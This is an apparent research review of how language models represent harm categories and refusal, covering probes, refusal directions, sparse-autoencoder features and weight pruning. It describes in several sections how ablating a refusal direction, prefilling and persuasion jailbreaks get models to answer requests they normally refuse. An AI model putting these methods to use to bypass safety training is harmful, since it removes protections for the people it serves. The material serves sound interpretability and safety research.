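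Llorente-Saguer's experiments also suggest that models represent a general distinction between harmful and harmless requests before safety training. In three of four model families, a direction fitted on the base model, before any training to follow instructions or refuse, worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned version, with AUROC at most 0.010 lower. In the fourth, Gemma-3, the direction turned by 73 degrees, and AUROC was 0.057 lower. The experiments did not cover separate categories of harm, so the distinctions between them could still come from safety training.

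Researchers can also compare two kinds of request directly, without a shared harmless set. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) compared harmful requests with another class of requests that Gemma-2-9B-IT refuses. The directions from ordinary prompts to each class had a cosine of 0.25. A classifier trained only on the two refused classes separated them perfectly, and ordinary prompts fell between them, so the separation did not depend on a shared baseline. The same method would probably separate fraud from hate too, but it could do so by topic alone.

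### Separating harm from topic

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) set out to measure how far probes respond to a request's topic rather than to harm. The study used pairs of requests on the same topic, one asking for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. For example, one request might involve deploying malware and the other analysing malware after an attack. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz checked and labelled each one.

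Schwarz trained probes on AdvBench and Alpaca in five open models. The probes scored 0.996 to 0.999 on new data of the same broad kind, but 0.701 to 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs, each made up of a harmful request and a harmless partner. At the threshold chosen during training, the probes flagged at least 66 of the 70 harmful requests in every model, but they also flagged 48 to 69 of the 70 harmless ones.

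Alarming vocabulary cannot account for all of these false alarms, because the same probes flagged at most three of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. (Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of them, so this result depends on how one builds the probe.) The probes mostly detected that a request touched on a dangerous subject. They also detected some harm, since the harmful request scored higher in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs. Text-only classifiers trained on the same data scored 0.535 and 0.567, barely better than chance, so the activations contributed information that the wording alone did not.

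In the three models where Schwarz trained new probes on matched pairs, AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995. The activations therefore contained the distinction between harm and topic, but the earlier probes had not learned it because they could fit their training data without it.

Matched pairs also have a weakness, because legitimate requests have their own typical wording and a probe can learn that wording instead of harm. A text-only classifier trained on Schwarz's pairs reached 0.955, and adding activations gave no measurable improvement.

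### What remains when general harm is removed

Park and colleagues' matched pairs address both the common baseline and, mostly, the topic. The researchers collected 100 pairs for each of CatQA's 11 categories and computed the general harm direction from another 100, drawn roughly equally from all categories. They used Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Park and colleagues then removed the component along the general direction from each category's direction to get the category residuals. If the general direction is (1, 0) and the direction for hate is (4, 3), the residual is (0, 3). They added each residual to the activations of harmless Alpaca instructions and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. Adapting a test from Zhao and colleagues, they measured how much more often the model answered "Certainly" instead of "No".

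The residuals for adult content and for a combined category of hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects. The effects were weak or close to zero for the other five categories (malware, economic harm, fraud, political campaigning and financial advice). Park and colleagues conclude that some residuals represent harm, while others mainly represent the subject matter of their category.

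The order of the categories was almost the same in all three models. Spearman correlations, which equal 1 when two rankings are identical, were 0.97 for Gemma and Llama, 0.92 for Gemma and Qwen, and 0.89 for Llama and Qwen. Chance cannot plausibly explain this agreement across 11 categories. But the taxonomy and test instructions were the same for all three models, so they could partly explain the order. Park and colleagues repeated the test on 100 new instructions and got consistent results, but they used the same pairs and directions.

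Some residuals also made models refuse harmless requests, but the models agreed less about which did so most, with correlations of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.59 between their rankings. Adult content caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama. In Qwen, the residual for hate raised judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but led to refusals only 1% of the time, while the one for illegal activity raised them by 5.1 points and led to refusals 7.1% of the time. This partly answers the worry that the matched pairs confuse harm with refusal, because Qwen would have refused far more often if the residual for hate were just a refusal signal.

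Wording could still explain some of the effects. In Park and colleagues' sample pair for hate, the harmful prompt is a request for a post mocking an ethnic group, and the harmless one is a request for a post celebrating a group's contributions. The two differ in tone as well as harm, and a direction for hostile tone might make any instruction seem more dangerous.

The experiment also does not show how much of a category's harm direction is residual. Park and colleagues scaled all residuals to the same length within each layer before adding them. This makes the categories comparable, but it gives a residual that is a tiny part of its category's direction the same strength as one that is half of it. The strong result for hate could therefore occur even if the common part is as dominant as Shah and colleagues reported.

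### How the choice of categories affects the residuals

The size of a category's residual also depends on which other categories are on the list, because the general harm direction is roughly an average over all of them. If the list includes many categories of one type, the average moves towards that type, and categories of another type have larger residuals. CatQA's categories for economic harm, fraud, malware and privacy violation all include ways of stealing money or data. Fraud, economic harm and malware are among the categories with weak residuals, whereas hate and adult content, which concern offensive material, have the strongest.

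Another constructed example shows that the list alone could produce such a pattern. Suppose a model represents the harm of theft as (1, 0) and the harm of offensive content as (0, 1), and judges how harmful a request is by adding the two numbers. A taxonomy with four categories of theft and three of offensive content gives a general direction of (4, 3), or (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to length 1. The residuals, also scaled to length 1, are

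theft: (0.6, −0.8), which changes the harm score by −0.2;

offensive content: (−0.6, 0.8), which changes it by +0.2.

Steering would suggest that offensive content has its own harm signal and theft does not, even though the model treats them identically. The results would be reversed with four categories of offensive content and three of theft. The −0.2 would be hard to see in an experiment like Park and colleagues', because a model that already answers "No" to nearly all harmless requests cannot answer "No" much more often.

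Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and the example does not show that this happened in Park and colleagues' experiment. But it does show that a weak residual for fraud is not good evidence that the model lacks a specific representation of fraud as harmful. Recomputing the general direction with different weights for the categories would test the explanation. If hate and adult content still ranked highest whatever the weights, their position would be less likely to depend on CatQA's choice of categories.

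### Why a residual can strengthen general harm later

Adding a residual usually moves later activations towards general harm, even though the residual is at right angles to general harm at the layer where researchers add it. To measure this, Park and colleagues intervened at one layer at a time and averaged the change in cosine similarity over all later layers. The increase was typically largest when they intervened in the middle-to-later layers, and it grew with steering strength.

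One explanation is that later layers combine specific signals into a general one. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first tracking general harm and the second tracking hate, and the next layer adds half of the second to the first. Adding the residual (0, 1) leaves general harm unchanged in the current layer but changes the next layer's activation by (0.5, 1), which raises general harm by 0.5. Such a model would detect hate separately and then pass that signal into a response that covers all harms, as the hypothesis of a shared core with category-specific parts describes.

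The increase could also occur without any such combination, because harm directions change from layer to layer. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* measured average cosines between self-harm directions of 0.76 to 0.92 for neighbouring layers, but only 0.14 to 0.38 between the first and last thirds of the model. If the general harm direction changes at a similar rate, with a cosine of 0.8 from one layer to the next, a vector at right angles to it in one layer can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with the next layer's direction. The activation could then move closer to the general harm direction even if the model passed the residual along unchanged.

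Most residuals had a larger effect than the five random directions that Park and colleagues used for comparison. But this is a weak test, because a random direction is nearly at right angles to every harm direction in every layer. A stricter comparison would use directions for harmless topics, such as the difference between ordinary questions about banking and those about gardening, after removing their overlap with general harm. If the residual for fraud raised later harm signals more than the direction for banking did, topic alone could not explain the effect.

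Park and colleagues note that they tested three models of similar size with one taxonomy, took directions from a single token position, and identified refusals by looking for fixed phrases. The models date from 2024 and have seven to nine billion parameters. It is unclear whether much larger models divide harm the same way.

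## Whether refusal works the same way for every kind of harm

A model could recognise fraud and hate as different harms and still refuse both in the same way. In Park and colleagues' experiments, some category residuals changed a model's judgement of harm but barely affected its refusals. Studies of refusal mostly find that a large part of it is common to all harmful requests. Refusals of different harms differ less from each other than from refusals of unclear or impossible requests.

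### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they compared the average activations for harmful instructions, pooled from four datasets, with those for harmless instructions from Alpaca. This gave many candidate directions, and they chose the one that best controlled refusal. Removing it from the activations made the models answer JailbreakBench requests that they had almost always refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests; for example, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

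If each kind of harm had its own refusal mechanism, removing a single direction should not have disabled refusal across such a mixed set. But averaging over pooled requests favours whatever they have in common, so this experiment could miss a smaller refusal signal specific to one category. Refusal in Llama 2 also depended on more than this direction. With its standard system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message), the largest version gave harmful answers to only 4% of HarmBench's requests after Arditi and colleagues removed the direction.

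### Judging harm and declining to answer

Chat software wraps each request in a template, so a few marker tokens come between the last word of the user's instruction and the start of the answer. Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt. They used four groups of requests, divided by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it.

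At the end of the instruction, the model's activations seem to reflect whether the request is harmful. At the end of the prompt, they seem to reflect whether the model will refuse. Harmful requests that the model answered were closer to other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but closer to answered harmless requests at the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that it refused were closer to other harmless requests at the end of the instruction, and to refused harmful requests at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, according to Zhao and colleagues' slides.

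Steering a model along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes it refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone cannot show that the directions do different things. A more informative test asks the model whether a request could cause harm and has it answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering towards harmfulness should favour "Certainly", whereas steering towards refusal should favour "No", because "No" is also a way to decline. Steering on harmless requests produced this pattern. When the user wanted to make a bomb, the model normally answered "Certainly", but either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No".

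Adding the refusal direction made the model deny that a bomb could cause harm, which is the opposite of what a cautious model should say. This supports the suspicion that the direction works shallowly. It seems to promote negative words regardless of what they mean in context.

Zhao and colleagues also found jailbreak prompts that suppressed the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. A classifier that used Qwen2's harmfulness signal correctly identified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens for harmful content, identified 17.8%. *HARC* (2026) builds on this finding with a training method that ties the two signals together, so that a model is more likely to refuse when it detects harm.

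Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions vary from one risk category to another, while refusal directions are more consistent. This is the most important result for harm taxonomies. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, which studies a different model family, is consistent with the finding on harmfulness directions. It found that the directions for subcategories of harm occupy "a shared yet structured geometric space" rather than converging to a single direction.

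Part of the contrast between harmfulness and refusal could come from where the experimenters measured activations. Activations at the end of an instruction probably carry information about its topic, which would make the directions for fraud and hate differ even if the model treated both simply as harmful. By the end of the prompt, the model is computing the first words of its response. Refusals of fraud and hate often begin with the same apology, so their refusal directions should look alike even if the refusals had different causes.

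### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues computed refusal directions for 11 sets of requests. Seven sets concern safety or content policy. Four of these come from SorryBench, a benchmark of requests that models should decline, and cover hate speech, crimes and civil wrongs, inappropriate topics, and advice that requires a professional. The other three are a general safety set from WildGuardMix, another from CoCoNot, and a set from XSTest. The remaining four sets, also from CoCoNot, contain requests that treat the model as human, have no determinable answer, exceed the model's abilities, or omit necessary information.

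The typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 include both comparisons between two harms and comparisons between a harm and something else. Results for Gemma-2-9B-IT show how much the two kinds of comparison differ. The last column gives the share of requests the model still refused after the researchers ablated one direction derived from safety requests.

| Requests | Cosine with the hate direction | Still refused after ablation |
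|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 1 | 0% |
| Crimes and civil wrongs | 0.92 | 0% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.86 | 0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 0.75 | 6% |
| No determinable answer | 0.56 | 45% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 0.50 | 45% |
| Treats the model as human | 0.42 | 45% |
| Incomplete | 0.42 | 34% |

Joad and colleagues computed each SorryBench category's direction repeatedly from different samples of prompts, and the results for a given category had an average cosine of 0.98 to 0.99. The directions for hate and crime have a cosine of 0.92, which puts them over 20 degrees apart, compared with about 8 degrees for repeated estimates of either one. That difference is clearly larger than sampling error, but the part the two directions share would still be over three times as long as the part specific to each. Of the four SorryBench categories, professional advice has the direction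 least similar to the others, which is consistent with models less readily classifying such requests as harmful.

Hierarchical clustering divided the directions most clearly into two groups, one containing the seven safety and policy sets and the other containing the remaining four. "Cannot do" and "unclear request" refusals are therefore grouped separately from refusals based on harm. The division doesn't follow a harm taxonomy, since hate and crime are in the same group.

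The choice of datasets affects these cosines. The harmless prompts for the CoCoNot and SorryBench sets came from WildGuardMix, so each direction also partly reflects the difference between two datasets. CoCoNot's safety direction has cosines of 0.55 to 0.72 with the four non-safety directions from the same dataset, compared with 0.13 to 0.31 for WildGuardMix's safety direction. A shared source may also have raised the cosine between the hate and crime directions, which is 0.92, while their cosines with the WildGuardMix direction are 0.70 and 0.73. However, the directions don't cluster by dataset alone, because CoCoNot's safety direction falls in the safety group.

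Differences in topic seem to matter less. A language model sorted the prompts into 18 subjects without seeing their refusal categories, and every category covered many subjects. Joad and colleagues had a model rewrite safety prompts as requests on the same topics that were beyond a model's abilities. Steering along the direction derived from these rewrites raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Directions from two other kinds of rewritten safety prompts had no such effect, and directions from three sets of prompts rewritten as safety prompts raised safety-based refusals only from 26 to between 30 and 33.

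Another difficulty is that chance cosines can be much larger at the end of the prompt than elsewhere. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson found that activations at the point where a model is about to answer vary along only 8 to 15 effective dimensions in four models. For random directions in d dimensions, about 95% of cosines lie within

±1.96 / √d,

which is ±0.03 for 4,096 dimensions but ±0.51 for 14.7, the value for OLMo-3. The four models did not include Gemma-2. If its activations are similarly concentrated, many of Joad and colleagues' cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 would be close to what chance could produce, and only the much higher ones between kinds of harm would be clear evidence of something shared.

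### How the two accounts fit together

Zhao and colleagues emphasise how consistent refusal directions are, whereas Joad and colleagues emphasise how distinct they are. Most of this disagreement comes from the categories each group compared. Zhao and colleagues compared kinds of harm. The low cosines that Joad and colleagues found mostly involve requests that the model declines for reasons other than harm, and their directions for hate, crime and inappropriate topics are close together.

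Joad and colleagues took their activations just before the answer, close to where Zhao and colleagues located refusal, and left earlier token positions to future work. They therefore didn't test whether harmfulness directions differ between categories at the end of the instruction.

The third difference is in the baseline. Joad and colleagues subtracted the average for harmless requests that the model answered from the average for harmful requests that it refused. These groups differ in both harm and refusal. In one of their checks, they computed directions from pairs of groups that differ only in whether the model refused:

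| Groups compared | What differs | Cosine with the direction in the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful and answered harmless | Harm and refusal | 1 |
| Refused harmful and answered harmful | Refusal | 0.47 |
| Refused harmless and answered harmless | Refusal | 0.10 |

The low values suggest that much of what Joad and colleagues call a refusal direction tracks harm. The last figure is uncertain because it rests on few examples, as models seldom refuse harmless requests. The harmful requests that models refused may also differ in severity from those they answered. Still, the high cosine between hate and crime could reflect a shared harm signal as much as a shared way of refusing. Only interventions can show whether the same mechanism controls refusal across categories.

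### Why steering and ablation seem to disagree

Joad and colleagues steered three models along each of the 11 directions and counted refusals on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Strong steering along any of the directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of each set. Llama and Qwen behaved similarly, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect. The researchers conclude that the directions work as a single control over how often a model refuses.

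However, steering at high strength hides differences between the directions. At a moderate strength, the seven safety and policy directions made Gemma refuse 96% to 100% of harmless prompts, compared with 47% to 71% for the other four. At a lower strength, the hate direction made it refuse 65% and the crime direction 66%. The description of refusal as a single knob therefore fits the different harms better than it fits all 11 kinds of refusal. But the experiment doesn't show whether steering along the hate direction makes a model refuse hate more readily than fraud, because the researchers counted all harmful prompts together.

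Ablation gave less uniform results than steering. In Gemma, removing any one of the 11 directions turned at most 14% of refusals into answers. In Qwen, removing the crime direction did so for 48% of refusals, and removing the hate direction for 6.5%. A model with only one refusal direction could produce both the steering and the ablation results, so they don't establish that refusal uses separate mechanisms for different harms.

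Suppose that a model refuses whenever its activation extends more than 3 units along a refusal direction u. A researcher has an imperfect estimate of u, called d, which has length 1 and a cosine of c with u. Starting from zero, steering with strength s moves the activation s × c units along u. The strength needed is therefore

3 / c, which is 3.3 for c = 0.9 and 6 for c = 0.5.

At strength 10, both estimates make the model refuse everything. Now suppose that a harmful request gives an activation of 5u. Ablating d leaves

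5(1 − c²), which is 0.95 for c = 0.9 and 3.75 for c = 0.5.

The first value is below 3, so the model answers, but the second is above 3, so the model still refuses. Unlike ablation, steering can make up for a poor estimate with more strength. A category's direction may therefore fail to remove refusals because it contains too much that is unrelated to refusing, such as topic or dataset style.

Better estimates had much larger effects. In Gemma, one direction from a separate selection of safety prompts turned 96% of refusals in the seven safety and policy sets into answers, but only 25% in the four others. This is strong evidence that refusals of different harms depend on something in common. In their summary, Joad and colleagues credit their best ablation results, 70% to 87% across the three models, to a direction that draws on all 11 sets. In their detailed results, however, directions of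 this kind average only 27% to 46%, so sampling every category isn't enough to recover the common part reliably.

The refusals that remain after ablating the safety direction are the main evidence for additional mechanisms. Refusal rates for the non-safety sets mostly stayed between about 0.3 and 0.5, with lower values for incomplete requests in Llama and Qwen. Gemma's rates are the easiest to interpret because Gemma refused all of these prompts before ablation. The researchers reused the same prompts for the other two models, which may not have refused them all even before ablation.

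The refusals that survive ablation may not need a refusal mechanism. A model that cannot process audio still cannot transcribe a recording after losing its refusal direction, and an incomplete question still requires more information. The automatic judge sometimes classifies such replies as refusals, as it did when a model was asked where to take a friend for dinner and replied with a question about what food the friend liked. Ablation may also activate backup mechanisms, since Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues on refusal features that stay dormant until others are suppressed.

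### Shared and specialised features

To look for common parts within these directions, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large stock:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₖdₖ.

Here x is the activation, each d is a feature's direction, and each z is how strongly that feature is active. Most of the z values are zero. The autoencoders for Gemma had 16,384 features at each layer they covered. For example, the activation (5, 2, 5) could be 5 × (1, 0, 1) + 2 × (0, 1, 0), where the first feature might respond to requests for wrongdoing and the second to computing.

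For each kind of refusal, Joad and colleagues ranked features by how much more often each was active on refused requests than on answered ones. Steering with the ten highest-ranked features for one kind of refusal reproduced the single-knob pattern, while random features had much weaker effects. Many features ranked highly for all kinds of refusal, and a smaller number ranked highly for only one or a few. The researchers interpret the first group as a reusable core and the second as features that shape the style or subject of a refusal.

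The amount of overlap is hard to determine. They report that about 880 of the top 1,000 features appear in all 11 lists, but this is impossible because, by their own counts, some pairs of lists share as few as 731. Long lists may also exaggerate the overlap. A Gemma activation has only about 90 active features at one of the layers they studied, according to *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, so a list of 1,000 probably includes many that are rarely active and have little to do with refusal.

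Some specialised features correspond to harm categories. GPT-4 labelled each feature from the prompts that activated it most, and described one in the hate set as targeted abuse and one in the crime set as requests for instructions on committing crimes. But a feature that responds to hateful vocabulary would get much the same label as one that helps the model refuse hate. The labels also depend on which prompts are used. One shared feature was labelled as being about harmful public communications in the combined data, but about unsupported media formats in the set of requests beyond the model's abilities.

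*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared harm categories from CatQA, which are closer to those in usage policies. After it set aside a common set of features, some of the remaining features were still shared between categories. The study kept only the seven categories that models refused more than 80% of the time, including fraud, adult content, and hate and violence. The four it left out were malware, privacy violation, political campaigning and financial advice. The evidence of sharing is therefore limited to harms that models reliably refuse, and refusal might work differently for a policy's less conventional prohibitions.

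### The wording of a refusal

Directions with the same effect on refusal rates can lead a model to give different reasons for refusing. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as human, it cited its limitations as an AI in every refusal, even though the prompts were harmful. When they used the direction for incomplete requests, it said the request was unclear in 76% of its refusals. For example, when asked how to steal money from an old woman, it replied that it couldn't understand the question. The directions for hate, crime and the other harms all led Gemma to refuse mainly on safety grounds. The effect on wording was less consistent in Llama and Qwen.

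In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova studied the wording of refusals while holding the decision to refuse nearly constant. They asked Gemma-2-9B-IT to reveal its system prompt, and its refusals normally referred to its being an AI. Adding a direction computed from harmful requests raised the rate of terms about danger and illegality from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same size gave rates of 1.13 to 2.16. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but its refusals now referred to harm to others. The reverse intervention, on harmful requests, had a much smaller effect, raising the rate of phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens.

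Khindkar and Povarova also removed sparse-autoencoder features associated with each kind of refusal. After they removed the harm features, the model refused 55% of harmful requests, down from 100%, but still refused every question about itself. After they removed the features for questions about itself, the model refused 35% of those questions and 95% of harmful requests. By a separate measure, it disclosed little more about itself than before, so most of the drop to 35% came from the model giving evasive answers instead of formal refusals.

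The two sets of features had their effects at different depths, which Khindkar and Povarova take as evidence of two independent mechanisms rather than two detectors that feed a common mechanism. The second view may still be right, because removing the harm features at a late layer also weakened refusals of questions about the model itself. This would be expected if the two kinds of refusal share a final step. The experiments used only 10 to 20 prompts per condition, and their harmful requests were about subjects such as drugs and weapons, so they do not compare, say, fraud with hate.

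### Which information leads to a refusal

A shared refusal mechanism could respond to one general harm signal or to many kinds of moral information. Reblitz-Richardson tried to distinguish these possibilities in OLMo-3, a model whose developer also released versions from earlier stages of training. The model's representation of moral content was essentially complete before safety training began, but its refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the nearest counterpart in the base model. Safety training therefore seems to have built most of the refusal mechanism on top of moral distinctions the model could already make.

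The main experiment used 42 pairs of similar requests that called for opposite moral judgements. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one request in a pair to the other and measured how far the model's signals for refusal and for moral judgement moved. He first copied the activations in full, then only the part within a limited number of directions that represent moral content. The table shows how much of the full copy's effect each limited copy reproduced.

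| Moral directions copied | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on moral judgement | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Effect on refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Copying more moral directions reproduced more of the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off after three. Copying a single harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, at least as much as copying all 16 moral directions. OLMo-3 thus seems to refuse based on a narrow harm signal, even when it uses richer moral information to judge the same request.

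The sample is too small to establish whether the two rows differ. A related estimate of the difference was 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. OLMo-3 is also an unusual model for studying refusal because it refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in a test of harmful intent.

Llama-3.1's refusals, by contrast, seem to depend on broader moral information. Copying moral content reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, compared with 0.59 for the harm direction alone. Removing its refusal direction also lowered its accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, whereas OLMo-3's fell only from 75% to 73%. Qwen2.5's results fell between those of the two models, but there were too few pairs to draw a clear conclusion. In GPT-OSS, refusal correlated mainly with harm, and changing the model's written reasoning could reverse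 its decision in either direction.

Reblitz-Richardson did not compare harm categories, but the two patterns have different implications for them. A model like OLMo-3 would rarely refuse requests in a category that produces only a weak general harm signal, even if it judged the conduct to be wrong when asked. A model like Llama-3.1 could still refuse such requests because of other moral content, and it might refuse two categories at the same rate for different reasons.

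## Removing the weights behind one kind of harm

Experiments on refusal show how a model declines a harmful request, but not how it writes a harmful answer when it doesn't decline. Orgad and colleagues studied how models write these answers in a paper from April 2026, since revised. They pruned the weights that contributed most to one kind of harmful answer and checked whether the model could still produce other kinds. If it couldn't, the different kinds must depend on some of the same weights.

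### Choosing the weights

The method starts from pairs of harmful requests and harmful answers. For each pair, the loss L = −log p(answer | request) measures how improbable the answer is under the model. Each weight W then gets an importance score, averaged over all pairs:

I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W.

The slope ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss changes as W increases. Setting W to zero changes the weight by −W, which changes the loss by −I(W) to a first approximation.

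Suppose a weight is 0.5 and the slope is −0.2. The score is −0.1, so removing the weight would raise the loss by about 0.1 and multiply the probability of the harmful answer by about e^(−0.1), or 0.90. A negative score means the weight helps produce the answer. If the slope were +0.2, the score would be +0.1 and the weight would make the answer less likely. Pruning methods usually ignore the sign, so they would rank these two weights equally. Orgad and colleagues kept the sign and pruned only weights with negative scores.

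Many weights that help a model write harmful answers also help it write any other answer. The researchers therefore scored the weights again on ordinary instructions from Alpaca, this time ignoring the sign to protect every weight with a large influence. They pruned the weights that ranked near the top for harmful answers but not for ordinary ones. These made up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with eight billion. In a talk about the project, Orgad (2026) said this usually meant pruning 100 or fewer weights from a matrix of about 16 million.

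The score rates each weight separately and assumes that the loss changes linearly, so it can't predict the effect of removing thousands of weights at once. The evidence for that effect comes from testing the pruned models.

### What the pruned models lost

The three main models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. Orgad and colleagues used AdvBench requests to choose which weights to prune, then tested the pruned models on five HEx-PHI categories: adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violation. An automatic grader, StrongREJECT, scored each answer from 0 to 1 based on how willing and specific it was.

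These models normally refuse such requests, which would hide whether they can still answer them, so the researchers used jailbreaks. One was prefilling, which supplies the opening words of a compliant answer. When prefilling was the only jailbreak used, pruning lowered Llama's average harm score from 0.55 to 0.04.

Much more of the ability survived a stronger test, which combined prefilling with ablation of the model's refusals. Llama's score on the five categories fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. The pruned weights matter most for requests like those used to find them, since the reductions were larger on AdvBench requests that the researchers had held back for choosing settings. With the best settings, Llama's score on those requests fell by 97%, while its score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell by at most ten percentage points.

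Ordinary abilities declined much less. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in the smaller Qwen model. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect on harmful answers or ordinary tasks. When the researchers applied their method to factual knowledge, both factual accuracy and harmful answers declined, so the method doesn't isolate every ability.

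Some of the pruned models failed by repeating a warning in a loop, and others by repeating a single letter. According to Orgad, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model produced gibberish, but only in response to harmful requests. Such a model may have lost one thing it needs to continue any answer it would normally refuse, rather than the separate skills of writing malware and writing hateful posts.

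If that one thing were a single step in the computation, pruning a short run of neighbouring layers should disrupt it. For refusal, intervening on a run of at most 16% of a model's layers had the same effect as intervening on all of them. For harmful answers, however, reproducing the full effect took half of Llama's layers, and even half were not enough in the Qwen models. The weights that support harmful answers are spread through much of the model, although they could still serve one function.

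### From malware to hate speech

To test whether the effect of pruning transferred from one category of harm to another, Orgad and colleagues had to exclude requests that belonged to both. For malware and privacy violation, for example, they chose weights using malware requests that did not involve privacy, and tested the pruned model on privacy requests that did not involve malware. They left out requests such as writing malware that steals personal data, and checked the test prompts by hand. Such overlap could have made two categories appear to share a mechanism when they did not. Excluding it left too few examples for some pairs, so the matrix of results has gaps.

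In all three models, pruning weights for one category made answers in other categories less harmful. In Llama, for instance, pruning the malware weights also reduced adult content, hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The first version of the paper reports this effect for all pairs of categories, and the revised version reports it for almost all.

Transfer was strongest in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose harm scores fell to about zero, and weaker in the larger one. Orgad explained that the larger model stayed more coherent after pruning, so its harm scores were slightly higher. The weaker results may therefore reflect how each model breaks down more than which harms it keeps separate.

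These results are strong evidence against a wholly separate mechanism for each category. They are much less useful for deciding between a single mechanism and a shared core with category-specific parts. To decide between those, we would need to know whether removing the weights chosen for malware impairs malware answers more than hate speech, but each test covered only the category that the researchers had left out when choosing weights.

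Heavy pruning could hide such a difference anyway. Suppose that a model's score in a category is the product of a shared part and a category-specific part, both equal to 1 before pruning. Pruning on malware might have these effects:

| Pruning | Shared part | Malware-specific part | Malware score | Hate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Light | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

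The model has a malware-specific part in both rows, but the scores differ by only 0.05 after heavy pruning. Orgad and colleagues put the standard error at roughly 0.05 for 150 prompts, which implies about 0.11 for the 30 prompts in one category. With that much error, the gap after heavy pruning would be hard to distinguish from noise, though the gap after light pruning would be obvious.

The harmful answers may also share a style, because a jailbroken version of each model wrote the answers used to score its weights. Its malware and hate speech answers may, for example, have the same stock openings or step-by-step format. Testing on a different dataset and protecting the weights needed for Alpaca both reduce this concern. A direct check would be to have the same jailbroken model answer harmless requests in AdvBench's style, then see whether pruning the weights behind those answers also reduces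 hate speech.

### How much the sets of weights overlap

The researchers also measured how much the sets of weights for different categories overlapped. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of weights in both sets by the number in at least one. The sets for malware and physical harm overlapped substantially, while the sets for physical harm and TriviaQA had almost no overlap. The same contrast appeared with other pairs of harms and in all three models.

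Chance cannot explain the overlap between harms. Two random sets that each contained 0.001% of a model's weights would have an index of about 0.000005. But trivia is a weak comparison, because its answers are short facts, while answers about malware and physical harm are often long sets of instructions. A comparison with harmless instructions, such as how to repair a bicycle, would better show how much of the overlap comes from harm.

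The overlap is also partial. Two random halves of the malware requests would not yield exactly the same weights either, so the partial overlap between malware and physical harm is evidence of category-specific weights only if it is smaller than the overlap between those halves.

### Whether safety training creates the separation

Orgad and colleagues suggest that safety training concentrates the production of harmful text in a small set of weights. To test this, they pruned OLMo-3 7B at successive stages of its training. The table shows the largest reduction in harm scores they achieved without lowering the model's TriviaQA score by more than ten percentage points. They did not run the second test on the first three versions.

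| Stage of training | Reduction with prefilling | Reduction with refusal also ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47% | – |
| Mid-training | 55% | – |
| Long-context training | 78% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation trains it to favour better answers over worse ones. After supervised fine-tuning, pruning worked well only while the model could still refuse, so pruning was mainly strengthening refusal. After direct preference optimisation, pruning reduced harmful answers even when refusal was ablated. The researchers conclude that training first adds a way to refuse and later separates the weights for harmful answers from those for ordinary tasks.

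Other models broadly fit this account. With prefilling and the same limit on lost accuracy, pruning reduced harm scores by 57% in the base version of Llama and by 95% in the instruction-tuned version. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, pruning reduced harm scores by 90%, but by 40% once the researchers ablated the model's refusals. The Qwen base models were already highly separable, but they produced refusals or warnings in 40% to 48% of their answers before pruning, which suggests their training data included examples of safe behaviour.

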